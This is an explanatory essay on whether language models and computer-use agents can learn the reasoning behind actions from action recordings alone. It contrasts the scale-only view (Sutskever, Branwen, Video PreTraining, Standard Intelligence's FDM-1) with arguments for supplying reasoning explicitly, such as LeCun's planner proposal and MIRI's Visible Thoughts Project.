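# Can language models learn the reasoning behind actions from the actions alone?

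## What it means to learn reasoning from actions

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of what an expert did. The expert may be a person at a computer, a driver, or a program such as a chess engine. These records are plentiful because software can log actions during ordinary work. Records of why the expert acted are much scarcer because somebody has to stop and write them. Some researchers expect that a large enough model, trained on enough actions, will infer the reasoning that produced them. Others think that designers have to supply the reasoning in some form.

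A recording of a bookkeeper entering invoices into a spreadsheet might capture the screen, every click and every keystroke. At one row, the bookkeeper stops, opens an old email, comes back and colours the row yellow. The recording shows these actions but not the reason for them. Perhaps the amount looked too large or the supplier was unfamiliar.

Companies do collect such data. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) described software that Meta was installing on its US staff's work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. The reported list did not include explanations. Meta suspended the programme after staff protests and an internal leak, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), and has not said whether the data was used to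 train a model.

### States, actions and behavioural cloning

A state is the situation in which someone chooses what to do, and an action is what they do. For the bookkeeper, the state is roughly what is on the screen, and an action is a click or some typed text. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Action-only data are records of states and actions that don't explain why the actions were chosen.

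*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built data of this form from recordings of people doing 22,625 tasks on their own computers. A typical task produced thousands of low-level signals, so the team merged key presses into strings of text and mouse movements into clicks and drags, which left an average of 18.6 steps per task. For the state, they used a frame of the screen video from before the action. For clicks, they chose a frame from before the pointer began to move, because at the moment of a click the pointer is already on the button, and a model could predict the click from the pointer alone. This addresses one instance of a general problem: training favours any feature of the state that predicts the action, whether or not the person relied on it.

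The same paper compares ten earlier datasets of phone and web use. Six contain no written thoughts, and the other four contain only short ones.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from action-only data. It treats the state as a question and the expert's action as the correct answer, and trains a policy to predict the answer. The penalty, or loss, for one recorded step is −log p(action | state). If the policy gave probability 0.9 to what the bookkeeper actually did, the loss is about 0.11; if it gave 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) writes the average over N recorded steps as

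L(π) = −(1/N) Σₖ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

where sₖ and aₖ are the k-th state and action and π is the policy. Training adjusts the network to make L small. As Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out, the same loss is the basis of ordinary language modelling. There the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

Nothing in this loss refers to reasons. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that a human operator can supply demonstrations without revealing how they decide. Practitioners also often split trajectories into state–action pairs and treat them as independent, which ignores the links between consecutive actions. If the bookkeeper colours a row as the first step of a plan to query it at the end of the month, the loss scores that step by itself.

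Foster and colleagues bound the error of such training in an idealised case, where the learner chooses from a finite set of policies Π that includes the expert's own. After training on n trajectories, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the learner's distribution of trajectories and the expert's is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. This bound approaches zero as n grows, so under these assumptions enough data does recover the expert's behaviour. But the theorem concerns only the distribution of trajectories, which is the same for two experts who behave identically for different reasons.

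### The rationale as a hidden variable

A rationale is the set of considerations that led to an action, whether or not anyone wrote them down. Statisticians would call it a hidden, or latent, variable: it affects the data without appearing in them. Write x for the state, y for the action and z for the rationale. Then

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

In words, the probability of an action is the sum, over all possible rationales, of each rationale's probability times the probability of the action given that rationale. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) used this sum for question answering, with z as the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, apply it to what they call silent experts, such as game solvers and classical planners, which choose an action without writing down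 a reason.

A small example shows why the hidden variable is a problem. Suppose the recordings contain many rows for large invoices from new suppliers, and the bookkeeper colours 70% of these rows yellow. Suppose also that on each row the bookkeeper considers only the size of the invoice or only whether the supplier is new. Here are two possible explanations.

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
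| Bookkeeper has size in mind | 50% of rows | 20% of rows |
| Colours the row, with size in mind | 90% | 90% |
| Bookkeeper has novelty in mind | 50% of rows | 80% of rows |
| Colours the row, with novelty in mind | 50% | 65% |
| Colours the row, overall | 0.45 + 0.25 = 70% | 0.18 + 0.52 = 70% |
| Size was the reason, given a coloured row | 0.45 / 0.70 = 64% | 0.18 / 0.70 = 26% |

The two accounts fit the recordings equally well, with a behavioural cloning loss of about 0.61 under either, but they differ on why the bookkeeper coloured a typical yellow row. A million more rows of the same kind would not show which account is correct.

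The two accounts also make different predictions about rows that the recordings lack. For a large invoice from a supplier the firm has used for years, account A predicts yellow 45% of the time and account B 18%, assuming that the bookkeeper's habits of attention stay the same and that a thought about novelty never leads to yellow when the supplier is familiar. Recordings that included such rows would have distinguished the accounts. More varied data can therefore distinguish explanations that more data of the same kind cannot. Whether variety is always enough is a question of identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data could single out one explanation from its rivals. Theorems about inferring goals from behaviour show that some ambiguity can remain even then.

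A model could also fit the 70% with no rationale at all, by associating rows of this kind with that number. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) separates two probabilities that the notation makes easy to confuse. The first, the sum over z, is the probability of an answer when the model writes out its thinking first, averaged over everything it might think. The second is the probability that the same model gives the answer without thinking first. Cloning bare actions trains the model to answer in this second way.

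Although y can be predicted directly from x, the hidden variable z can still help. According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), z is useful when p(y | x) is harder to model than p(z | x) and p(y | x, z), because it turns one difficult inference into a chain of easier ones. The gain is probably negligible for yellow rows but could be large for a long calculation.

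### Three meanings of "extracting the reasoning"

People who ask whether a model has learned the reasoning behind actions may mean any of three achievements, and much of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing them.

One is transfer, which means acting well in new situations where only knowing the reasons would help. The robot tasks in *RoboSemanticBench* (2026) are a clear example. The robot receives a multiple-choice question that involves a calculation and has to pick up the block whose colour stands for the right option, for example red for A or green for B. The standard demonstrations contain the question, the camera images and the arm's movements, but not the calculation. *RoboSemanticBench* used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to add the calculation afterwards. The robot could handle a familiar question by repeating a memorised movement, but a new question requires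 the calculation or something equivalent to it.

A test of transfer has to use situations in which the habit and the reason lead to different actions, as with the large invoice from a familiar supplier. New situations alone are not enough, because old habits often carry over to them. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) argues that cloning raw browser actions tends to pick up correlations specific to a page and miss the reusable strategy that made the demonstration succeed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is acting, since success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the policy meets. A failure in a new situation may therefore reflect gaps in the demonstrations more than a failure to learn the reasons.

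Another achievement is latent planning, which means working out later steps in the network's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) without writing them down. Suppose a chess network gives up its queen and mates two moves later. It may have computed the opponent's reply and the mate, or it may have learned to associate similar positions with queen sacrifices. The move is the same either way, so telling which happened requires looking inside the network. Some networks are designed to take unwritten steps. For example, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) examines latent reasoning models that feed their own hidden state back to themselves a fixed number of times before answering, instead of writing out intermediate steps. An ordinary network trained on moves isn't designed this way, and whether it learns to plan anyway is an empirical question.

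The last is faithful explanation, which means stating in words the considerations that actually produced an action. The action may be the demonstrator's or the model's own, and a model could be right about one and wrong about the other. *EgoLAP* (2026), a work on learning robot skills from first-person video, adds explanations to action labels. The label for someone kneading dough gives only the motion of the hands. The added rationale is that kneading requires deforming the dough against the bowl, and that both palms are already in contact with it. This is physically sensible and may well help a robot, but it is weaker evidence about the person in the video, who may have been following a habit and thinking about something else. The procedure that wrote the rationale already had the correct action, and Yang and colleagues warn that explanations written this way can be plausible but have no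 causal link to the action.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Chess endgame tablebases store the best result for every position with only a few pieces. A program that consults one plays those positions perfectly without planning during the game. A weak chess engine looks several moves ahead but still loses because it misjudges the positions it reaches. A strong engine plans and wins but cannot explain its reasoning in words. A commentator may correctly explain a grandmaster's move without being able to find it in a game.

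Transfer, latent planning and faithful explanation require different evidence. Performance in well-chosen new situations is evidence about transfer. Testing for latent planning requires measuring the activations and, better, intervening on them. Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires some independent knowledge of what caused the action, which is hard to get for a network and often harder for a person.

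### Scale and structure

The two camps disagree about what it takes to get these results. On the scale-only view, a model needs only enough scale to infer the reasoning behind the actions. Scale means the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the amount of data, and the compute (the amount of arithmetic) used in training. On the structured view, designers must supply reasoning in the data, the training signal or the design of the system, and there are five main ways to do so.

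| Kind of structure | What it adds to states and actions | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Written thoughts | Text giving the considerations behind an action | Data |
| Search traces | A log of the alternatives tried and where each led, dead ends included | Data |
| Value labels | A score for how good a state or action is, such as an engine's estimate of the chance of winning | Data or training signal |
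| World model | Predictions of the next state from the current state and an action | Design |
| External planner | A separate program that searches through sequences of actions | Design |

According to Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the main component of the company's computer-use model, FDM-1, predicts the next key press or mouse movement. That makes the component a policy, although the company calls it a "forward dynamics model", which sounds like a world model.

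The line between scale and structure is also less sharp than it looks in the table. A reward for reaching the right answer adds information that the actions lack, but the model must still find the reasoning itself. The training data can also blur the line, because developers first train (pretrain) language models on ordinary text that is full of written reasons. These include annotated chess games, worked proofs, code comments, and forum posts on why a spreadsheet formula fails. If researchers then train such a model on actions alone and it transfers well, the result does not show that the actions were enough, because the model may be matching the new actions to reasons in its pretraining text.

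Few language models, then, are a pure test of the scale-only view. FDM-1 comes closer than most. It learned from a corpus of 11 million hours of screen recordings, with no chain of thought and without starting from a language model, but its training also included about 1.25 trillion tokens of transcripts. Standard Intelligence stresses that most actions have no transcript before them, so the transcripts fall far short of giving a written reason for every click. But people's screens also contain a lot of text, some of which explains what they are doing.

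## The case that scale is enough

The argument for training on actions alone is older than FDM-1, and people first made it about text. It has four parts. Actions depend on reasons, so the best predictor of actions must model the reasons. Shortcuts that predict actions without modeling the reasons fail when the data is varied. Records of actions far outnumber records of reasons. Finally, general AI methods that use more computation have often beaten systems with human knowledge built in. Not all of the people best known for these claims accept the whole argument.

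### Why good prediction might require modelling reasons

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made this case briefly in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that a system trained to predict the next token might never surpass people. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". That reality includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, all of which he thought a model could deduce from next-token prediction. He thought such a model might even extrapolate from ordinary people to how someone far more capable would act.

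The bookkeeper example shows how this could work for actions. Under account A, the bookkeeper has size in mind on half of the rows and colours 90% of those rows, and has novelty in mind on the rest and colours 50% of them. Suppose the bookkeeper keeps the same consideration in mind for a whole day. A policy that predicts 70% on every row has an average loss of 0.61. A policy that infers the day's consideration from the morning's rows can predict 90% or 50% in the afternoon, when its average loss is about 0.51. Training favours the second policy, although nobody labelled the days.

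The possible saving is the mutual information between the action y and the rationale z, given the state x:

I(y; z | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, z)

Here H is the average loss of the best possible prediction, so the loss in the example falls by 0.61 − 0.51 = 0.10. A policy can achieve such a reduction only if the rationale changes the action and also leaves traces earlier in the record. If the bookkeeper's attention switched at random from row to row, a constant 70% would be the best available prediction, and training would give no incentive to model the reason. Even when both conditions hold, the policy needs only an internal variable that tracks two kinds of day, and nothing in the loss ties that variable to the ideas of size and novelty.

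Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a response to OpenAI's 2020 release of the language model GPT-3, makes the argument at greater length. Branwen calls humans "the cyanobacteria of AI" because they constantly give off data, as cyanobacteria gave off the oxygen that filled the atmosphere. Branwen argues that this data, which includes writing, videos and "data exhaust", implicitly relies on logic and causality. The essay then follows a text model through training, measuring its loss in bits per character.

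| Rough loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing yet |
| 5 | How often letters and spaces occur |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, and some punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| 2 | Word order that starts to make sense |
| 1–2 | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| 0.7 | About what people achieve on the same task |

The later gains come from correcting rarer mistakes. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random for someone called Janelle has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than a model that always picks the right pronoun. Forgetting that a character in a story has died raises the loss by far less. Branwen infers that the last reductions in loss require the most understanding, because the model has already learned the easy statistics by then.

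This also means that the reward for reasoning is a very small part of the loss, which is one of the doubts Branwen raises. Learning to reason might take more text than exists, or the model might use its capacity to learn more and more surface facts. Branwen replies that GPT-3 worked. But GPT-3 learned from text, where people often write down their reasons, and screen recordings are probably harder to learn from. Most recorded steps are routine, such as moving the pointer to the obvious next button. Branwen also observes that nearly everyone performs everyday actions well, and that people differ mainly in rare choices, some of which play out over a lifetime. A recording may contain few of these choices and end before their consequences appear.

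Sutskever made a related concession in 2023, saying that models were bad at multi-step reasoning when they could not "think out loud" and quite good when they could, though he expected better models and special training to bring significant improvement. A policy that outputs only clicks and keystrokes cannot think out loud.

### Variety and the supply of data

A cloned policy can achieve a low loss for the wrong reasons. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), which describes a competition entry that came fifth of ten finalists, lists two familiar weaknesses of the method. One is distributional shift, in which the policy's own actions lead it into situations unlike those in the training data. The other is causal confusion, in which the model does not learn which observations caused the action.

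The scale-only answer to causal confusion is more varied data. Branwen calls neural networks "lazy" because training first finds memorised answers and superficial cues, which are the easiest to represent. Addition is the essay's main example. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take, so memorising a small dataset takes less space than learning the method. But there are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers, and each extra digit multiplies the count by a hundred. With enough varied sums, the general method becomes the simplest way to predict them.

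Branwen finds a similar pattern in Procgen and CoinRun, two sets of computer-generated game levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each one individually and got worse at other levels, while agents trained on thousands began to solve new ones.

More game levels help because the new levels differ from the old ones in the same ways the old ones differ from each other. More recordings may not vary in the ways that reveal reasons. Recordings of ten thousand bookkeepers would almost certainly include large invoices from familiar suppliers, the case that separates account A from account B. But those bookkeepers would have their own reasons, so the extra rows might not reveal why the first bookkeeper coloured a row.

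Action records have a large advantage in quantity. The internet holds millions of hours of video of film editing, live coding and video games. Standard Intelligence estimates that the largest open dataset of computer actions has under 20 hours of full-rate video. That dataset is small because contractors have to label the recordings, and they would work even more slowly if they also had to explain each step.

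### What the bitter lesson supports

The historical part of the argument comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and reward. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but progress levels off and an approach that simply uses more computation overtakes it. In chess, a program using massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, and Sutton describes similar histories in speech recognition and computer vision.

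Supporters of training on raw actions often appeal to this essay. In *Standard Intelligence*, an announcement about the company of that name, the venture capital firm Sequoia calls the company's approach "deeply 'bitter lesson'-pilled" and says the plan is to "let the generality emerge from the data". Sequoia has a financial interest in that plan because it led the company's latest funding round.

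The essay supports a weaker claim than this. Sutton says that two methods, search and learning, scale without apparent limit. His example of learning in games is self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, and he does not mention imitating people. Search is also one of the components that advocates of the structured view would add, in the form of an external planner. The 1997 chess program relied on search and hardly learned. Its success counts against hand-coded chess knowledge, but it gives no reason to think that a policy can do without search. Sutton's criticism applies more directly to written rationales, since they put human ways of thinking into the system.

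Sutton has since rejected imitation as a foundation for intelligence. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he said that large language models learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", which is also a fair description of behavioural cloning. In his view, a system that copies people does not acquire their model of the world, so it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. He also thinks the system has no goal, and therefore no standard for judging one action better than another.

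Patel asked whether language models were an instance of the bitter lesson. Sutton replied that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Training a model on a corpus of human clicks likewise combines massive computation with human knowledge.

Sutskever's emphasis has changed too. In a later interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said it was giving way to an age of research. He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything. He said that pretraining data are finite and that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique, but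 has a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours.

This does not contradict what Sutskever said in 2023. The earlier claim was about what a model would have to understand to predict well enough, and the later one was about how far existing training gets. He still described pretraining data as containing people's thoughts. But when Patel asked whether pretraining also gives a model an implicit value function, a sense of whether things are going well before the final result is known, he said it could but that this was "not 100% obvious". A planner needs this sense to abandon a bad approach early.

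### Video PreTraining

Online videos show what happened on the screen, but they usually lack the keystrokes and mouse movements that a policy has to learn. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) inferred these actions for Minecraft, an open-ended game of gathering materials and building. The OpenAI team paid contractors to play while software logged their actions, then used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action from its visible effects. They used this model to label about 70,000 hours of web video, and trained a policy with half a billion parameters to predict the labels by behavioural cloning.

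The labelling model and the policy predict the same thing from different evidence. If o₁ to o_T are the frames of a video and aₜ is the action at time t, then

labelling model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T)

policy: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

The labelling model is shown what happened next. If an inventory window opens, the player has just pressed the key that opens it. The policy has to predict the key press before the window appears, and that press depends on what the player wants. Baker and colleagues found that inverse dynamics needed about a hundredth as much data as cloning, which they explain by saying that cloning must "infer intent". The labelling model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly. In a smaller test, the benefits of extra contractor data levelled off after about 100 hours, which cost about $2,000. Recording actions for a dataset as large as the web corpus would have cost millions of dollars.

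The gap in data efficiency supports the first premise of the scale-only view, that human actions depend on more than the visible state. It does not show that the policy learned what else they depend on. The evidence on that is how the policy played. It learned to chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and build a crafting table, which takes a proficient player about 970 consecutive actions. But it made only 0.19 tables per hour of play, compared with the contractors' 5.44, and it got no further through the game's sequence of tools.

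After the team fine-tuned the policy on a narrower set of recordings, of contractors building a house, it made 213 times as many crafting tables and began to make stone tools. The benefit of fine-tuning kept growing with longer pretraining, even though the policy's play without fine-tuning had stopped improving a third of the way through. The policy had apparently kept learning things that it did not use until it was fine-tuned, which is encouraging for the scale-only view.

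The effect of scale itself is harder to judge. Policies made crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of data, and after fine-tuning, only the policy trained on the full 70,000 hours made stone tools. But that policy had half a billion parameters and the others had 71 million, so the improvement may be due as much to model size as to data.

A second finding complicates the argument that lower loss indicates better understanding. The policy's loss on contractor recordings outside its training set began to rise after seven passes through the web data, but its performance in the game did not fall. Baker and colleagues report that loss did not consistently predict performance.

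The hardest task was to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. Cloning alone never came close to making one, so the team added reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe. An agent that started from random behaviour received almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. One that started from the cloned policy learned to build furnaces but failed to smelt iron. One that started from a version fine-tuned on videos of the early game made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 12% for human players with the same goal.

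This result bears on a disagreement between Patel and Sutton. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, from which it succeeds often enough to learn by trial and error. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly because researchers get locked into that approach. In Minecraft, at least, starting from imitation let the agent learn to make a diamond pickaxe, whereas without it the agent earned almost no reward. But the agent also received rewards for the intermediate steps of the plan, so it did not have to discover them from human actions.

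### FDM-1

Researchers have since extended inverse dynamics from games to ordinary software. *Watch and Learn* (2025) trained a model on more than 600,000 transitions between web pages to infer the action taken between two successive screens. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos, and training on them raised an agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer tasks, from 9.3% to 15.8%. According to Standard Intelligence, however, *VideoAgentTrek* pairs its screenshots and actions with chains of thought, so the gain cannot be credited to actions alone.

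FDM-1, which Standard Intelligence announced in February 2026, did not use chains of thought or start from a language model. The company built it in three stages.

1. It trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings that contractors had labelled. The model fills in the actions it is most confident about first and uses them to help with the rest. It needs to see later frames because some actions have no immediate visible effect. Copying text, for example, shows up only when the user pastes it.
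2. It used this model to label its corpus of 11 million hours of video.
3. It trained FDM-1 on a portion of the labelled corpus to predict the next key press or mouse movement from the preceding frames and actions.

Standard Intelligence's main technical advance over Video PreTraining is a longer memory. Video PreTraining's Minecraft policy could use only about six seconds of play at a time, while Standard Intelligence compresses video enough to fit an hour and 40 minutes into a million tokens. This matters for learning the reasons behind actions because a reason can come long before the action. A bookkeeper may read an email at ten o'clock and colour a row because of it at eleven, and a policy limited to six seconds of video cannot connect the two.

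FDM-1 also learns to look ahead a little by predicting, with every mouse movement, where the next click will land. The recordings already contain this target, but it probably covers no more than a second or two of the user's intentions.

FDM-1's training includes 1.25 trillion transcript tokens, mainly for later instruction-following and what the company calls "general language grounding". Even if each token is only one character, that is roughly 200 billion words, from which a model could learn a lot about how people explain themselves.

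Standard Intelligence evaluated successive versions of FDM-1 on six tests of its own, with 5,000 attempts per task each time. The tests cover typing, verbal memory, symbolic memory, hitting targets with the mouse, manipulating interfaces and computer-aided design (CAD). The company reports that FDM-1 consistently improves with scale. Training on automatically labelled video gave better results than training on contractor recordings for hitting targets, symbolic memory and interface manipulation. Typing and verbal skills improved more slowly with the labelled video than with contractor data, which the company attributes to errors in the automatic labels.

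These results support the labelling method and suggest that more video improves basic computer skills, but they provide much less evidence about reasoning. Both sides of the comparison use bare actions, so it cannot show what written reasons would have added. Typing and hitting a target need little planning, and the memory tests depend more on remembering information than on working out consequences. CAD is the most promising of the six, because an early choice of shape can make a later operation easy or impossible. But a model can also complete a familiar design by following a routine it has seen many times. A test of planning would have to include unfamiliar designs in which the usual first step causes problems much later.

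The demonstrations have similar limits. In one, FDM-1 makes a gear in the design program Blender on a virtual machine that allows "forking", which means saving the computer's state and starting many attempts from that point. The company describes this as a way to use extra computation at test time. If the gear was chosen from many attempts, the result is partly due to that selection, which is a simple form of search outside the model. In another, FDM-1 finds a bug in a mock banking app by visiting as many different states as possible, a task that depends more on broad exploration than on lookahead.

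The driving test is better evidence of transfer. After fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data, FDM-1 steered a real car around a block in San Francisco with the arrow keys. It started at 50% accuracy in choosing between left, right and no action, well above a model with the same video encoder but no training on internet video, and it improved faster with more driving data. Something learned from computer use evidently carried over to driving, though following a street and turning corners requires quick reactions more than long plans.

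Standard Intelligence itself presents more video as only part of the answer. In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, the company says that its latest funding, which SiliconANGLE's *Standard Intelligence raises $75M to develop efficient computer use models* (2026) dates to 30 April, will let it increase computation by several orders of magnitude. It expects video pretraining to lead to superhuman performance on general computer tasks. But it also says that truly transformative models must explore new environments and generalise far beyond their training data, and that this requires "a substantial shift from the current paradigm of model training".

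Competing systems have also advanced since the FDM-1 announcement, which said that agents built on vision-language models could not handle long tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and promoted its ability to use a computer, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no successor to FDM-1 and no outside evaluation comparing it with such agents.

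## The case that reasoning must be supplied

Most supporters of the structured view accept that actions carry some information about reasons. They argue that the information is too limited, that a policy has too little time to use it, that copying fails when circumstances change, or that people need to see a system's reasons in order to correct it. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

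### What an action leaves out

A recording of someone's actions leaves out the options they considered and rejected. Before colouring the row yellow, the bookkeeper may have thought of paying the invoice, phoning the supplier or asking a manager, but the recording shows only the yellow row. The rejected options may be more useful than the action to someone learning the job, because they include the mistakes a beginner would make.

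An action can leave out most of the reasoning behind it, as a rough calculation for chess shows. If a player has 30 legal moves, the chosen move conveys at most log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits of information. Suppose the player considered three moves, three replies to each, and three answers to each reply. That makes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 positions, and recording only whether each is good or bad could take up to 39 bits.

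A large collection of games reveals more about a player's standards than a single move does, because a move the player rejects in one position will be right in another. But the collection does not show how the player deliberated over any particular move, including which ideas failed and when the player gave up on them. A learner in a new position has to go through something like that process itself.

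There is some direct evidence that thoughts contain information that visible behaviour lacks. *ThoughtTrace*, by Jin, Li and colleagues, collected 2,206 conversations between 1,058 people and 20 language models, along with 10,556 notes giving the people's reasons for sending a message or their reactions to a reply. It then tested how well three leading language models could predict a user's next message. The predictions averaged 21.6 for similarity of meaning to the real message when the models saw only the conversation so far, and 30.6 when they also saw the notes. Some of the gain may come from notes that more or less state what the user is about to write. The models also had the notes when predicting, so the result does not show that training on such notes would help a model that later has to predict without them.

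### A fixed amount of computation

A person can think about a decision for a second or for a day. A standard neural network policy passes the state through its layers once to output an action, so it does about as much arithmetic for an obvious click as for the choice on which the whole task depends. A language model with 10 billion parameters does roughly 20 billion operations for each token, easy or hard.

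The tighter limit is on how many operations can happen one after another. Each layer needs the output of the layer before it, so a network with 60 layers can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps in one pass. Some long calculations still fit because they can be rearranged. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps, but adding them repeatedly in pairs takes only ten rounds. Other calculations, such as working out what an arbitrary computer program will do after many steps, seem to have no such shortcut. If an expert spent an afternoon on reasoning of that kind, a policy of fixed depth cannot repeat it in a single pass, however many examples it has trained on. It can at best learn which conclusions experts tend to reach in situations that look similar.

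Written thoughts relax this limit. A model makes one pass through the network for each token it writes, and later passes can use that token, so a few hundred words of thought give the model several hundred passes before it acts. Mathematicians have also proved that intermediate steps can make some tasks easier to learn.

The fixed amount of computation in each pass is a serious obstacle mainly for decisions that need long thought and differ from anything in training. A policy that acts many times gets many passes, and it can leave notes for itself on the screen, such as a subtotal typed into a spare cell. A system can also do its slow thinking in advance. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes running a slow planner and then training a fast policy to output the planner's actions in one pass. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, is a prominent critic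 of relying on scale, yet this step of his proposal is behavioural cloning with a planner as the expert.

### When the expert would think again

Suppose the bookkeeper marks in yellow every row with an amount over 5,000 dollars, and an invoice arrives for 90,000 yen, which is a few hundred dollars. The bookkeeper notices the currency, converts the amount and leaves the row unmarked. A policy that has learned to associate large numbers with yellow would mark the row without checking the currency.

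LeCun distinguishes two ways of learning from an expert, which would give different results here. One trains a policy to reproduce the expert's actions. The other uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer an objective the expert seems to be pursuing, then plans to achieve it. He argues that an unexpected change can make a fixed behaviour useless, whereas a system with an objective can look for another way to satisfy it. A system that understood that the yellow rows were meant to catch unusually large payments would have a reason to convert the yen.

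Recordings do capture some of the checking people do before they act. The bookkeeper who opened an old email before colouring a row was visibly checking something, and a policy could learn to check emails when a row looks odd. More recordings would contain more examples like this. But recordings show only the outward part of checking, so the policy would still have to work out what the email implies.

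### Reasons that people can check

If a policy colours the yen invoice yellow, a supervisor can mark the action as wrong, but the mark does not identify the mistaken belief behind it. If the policy first writes that the invoice is for 90,000 dollars, the supervisor can see the mistake, correct that line and check whether the action changes.

This argument is about oversight and would hold even if training on actions alone produced equally capable models. It depends on the written reasons being faithful, because correcting a written reason achieves little if something else produced the action.

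People who accept these arguments disagree about the remedy. Some want to put reasons in the data, usually as text, as in the Visible Thoughts Project. Others want an architecture that works out consequences for itself, as in LeCun's proposal, and do not much care whether anyone can read its intermediate steps.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced a project to test whether training language models to produce visible thoughts would make them easier to understand. MIRI thought the models might also become more capable but said this was not the goal. It had first tried to run the project privately, in mid-2021, because of the possible gain in capability, and it went public when the work moved too slowly.

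MIRI chose text adventure games, in which a player types what a character does and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Language models already ran such games with modest success, and MIRI expected that introspective authors could record how they decided to continue a story. It wanted the thoughts that went into writing the text, not explanations of what had happened in the story.

In MIRI's sample, the player's character, a new student at a magical academy, hears a shout on the way to breakfast with a roommate, Lior. The player asks what it was. The dungeon master's thoughts come before the answer. The shout is from Morven, an aggressive first-year Fire mage who has just discovered a zombie and will attack it with fire, out of sight. Lior recognises the voice and knows about the fire magic but not the zombie, so will worry that Morven is about to set something alight. The player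 sees only the answer, in which Lior identifies Morven and hopes the Academy is not about to burn.

That answer does not mention a zombie. A model trained on the story alone would have to infer from a remark about fire and a later zombie attack that the dungeon master had connected them from the start. The thoughts make that connection explicit and record which character knows what.

MIRI's format marked different kinds of thought in different ways.

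| Marking | Kind of thought | Example from the sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reasoning about the fictional world | Lior will worry about a fire |
| Round brackets | Reasoning about the story as a story | The shout introduces the premise |
| Square brackets | Facts to remember later | Morven is a Fire mage |

Authors could also use curly braces for moments when the story had no obvious way forward and the dungeon master had to back up and rethink. In its guide, MIRI asked them to show the questions, constraints and possibilities the dungeon master was considering, in an attempt to record what a finished story leaves out.

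A complete game, or run, would have about 1,000 steps, each with around 250 words of thoughts, 50 words of story and a player action of 2 to 20 words, for a total of about 300,000 words. MIRI wanted about 100 runs, or 30 million words, which it estimated would take 20 author-years. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and a further $1 million for 100 more. The rate for the first ten comes to $20 a step, about what OpenAI paid for an hour of recorded Minecraft play. The dataset would still have been small for training a language model, since GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, several thousand times as many. MIRI therefore planned to retrain an existing model such as GPT-3.

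The plan was to train the model in two modes. Write h for the recent history of the game, z for the author's next thought and y for the next piece of story. The losses are then

thought mode: −log p(z | h)

story mode: −log p(y | h, z)

Because z is in the data here, each mode is a simple prediction task.

This training does not guarantee that the story follows from the thoughts, because story mode also receives the history and could learn to ignore z. MIRI's answer was to edit the thoughts. If someone changes the zombie in Morven's path to a burglar in the thoughts, the story should change to match. MIRI also hoped that an untrained reader could use the thoughts to predict what would happen next. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for AI safety plans that relied on readable thoughts, but he wanted evidence on whether models could work through such thoughts at all.

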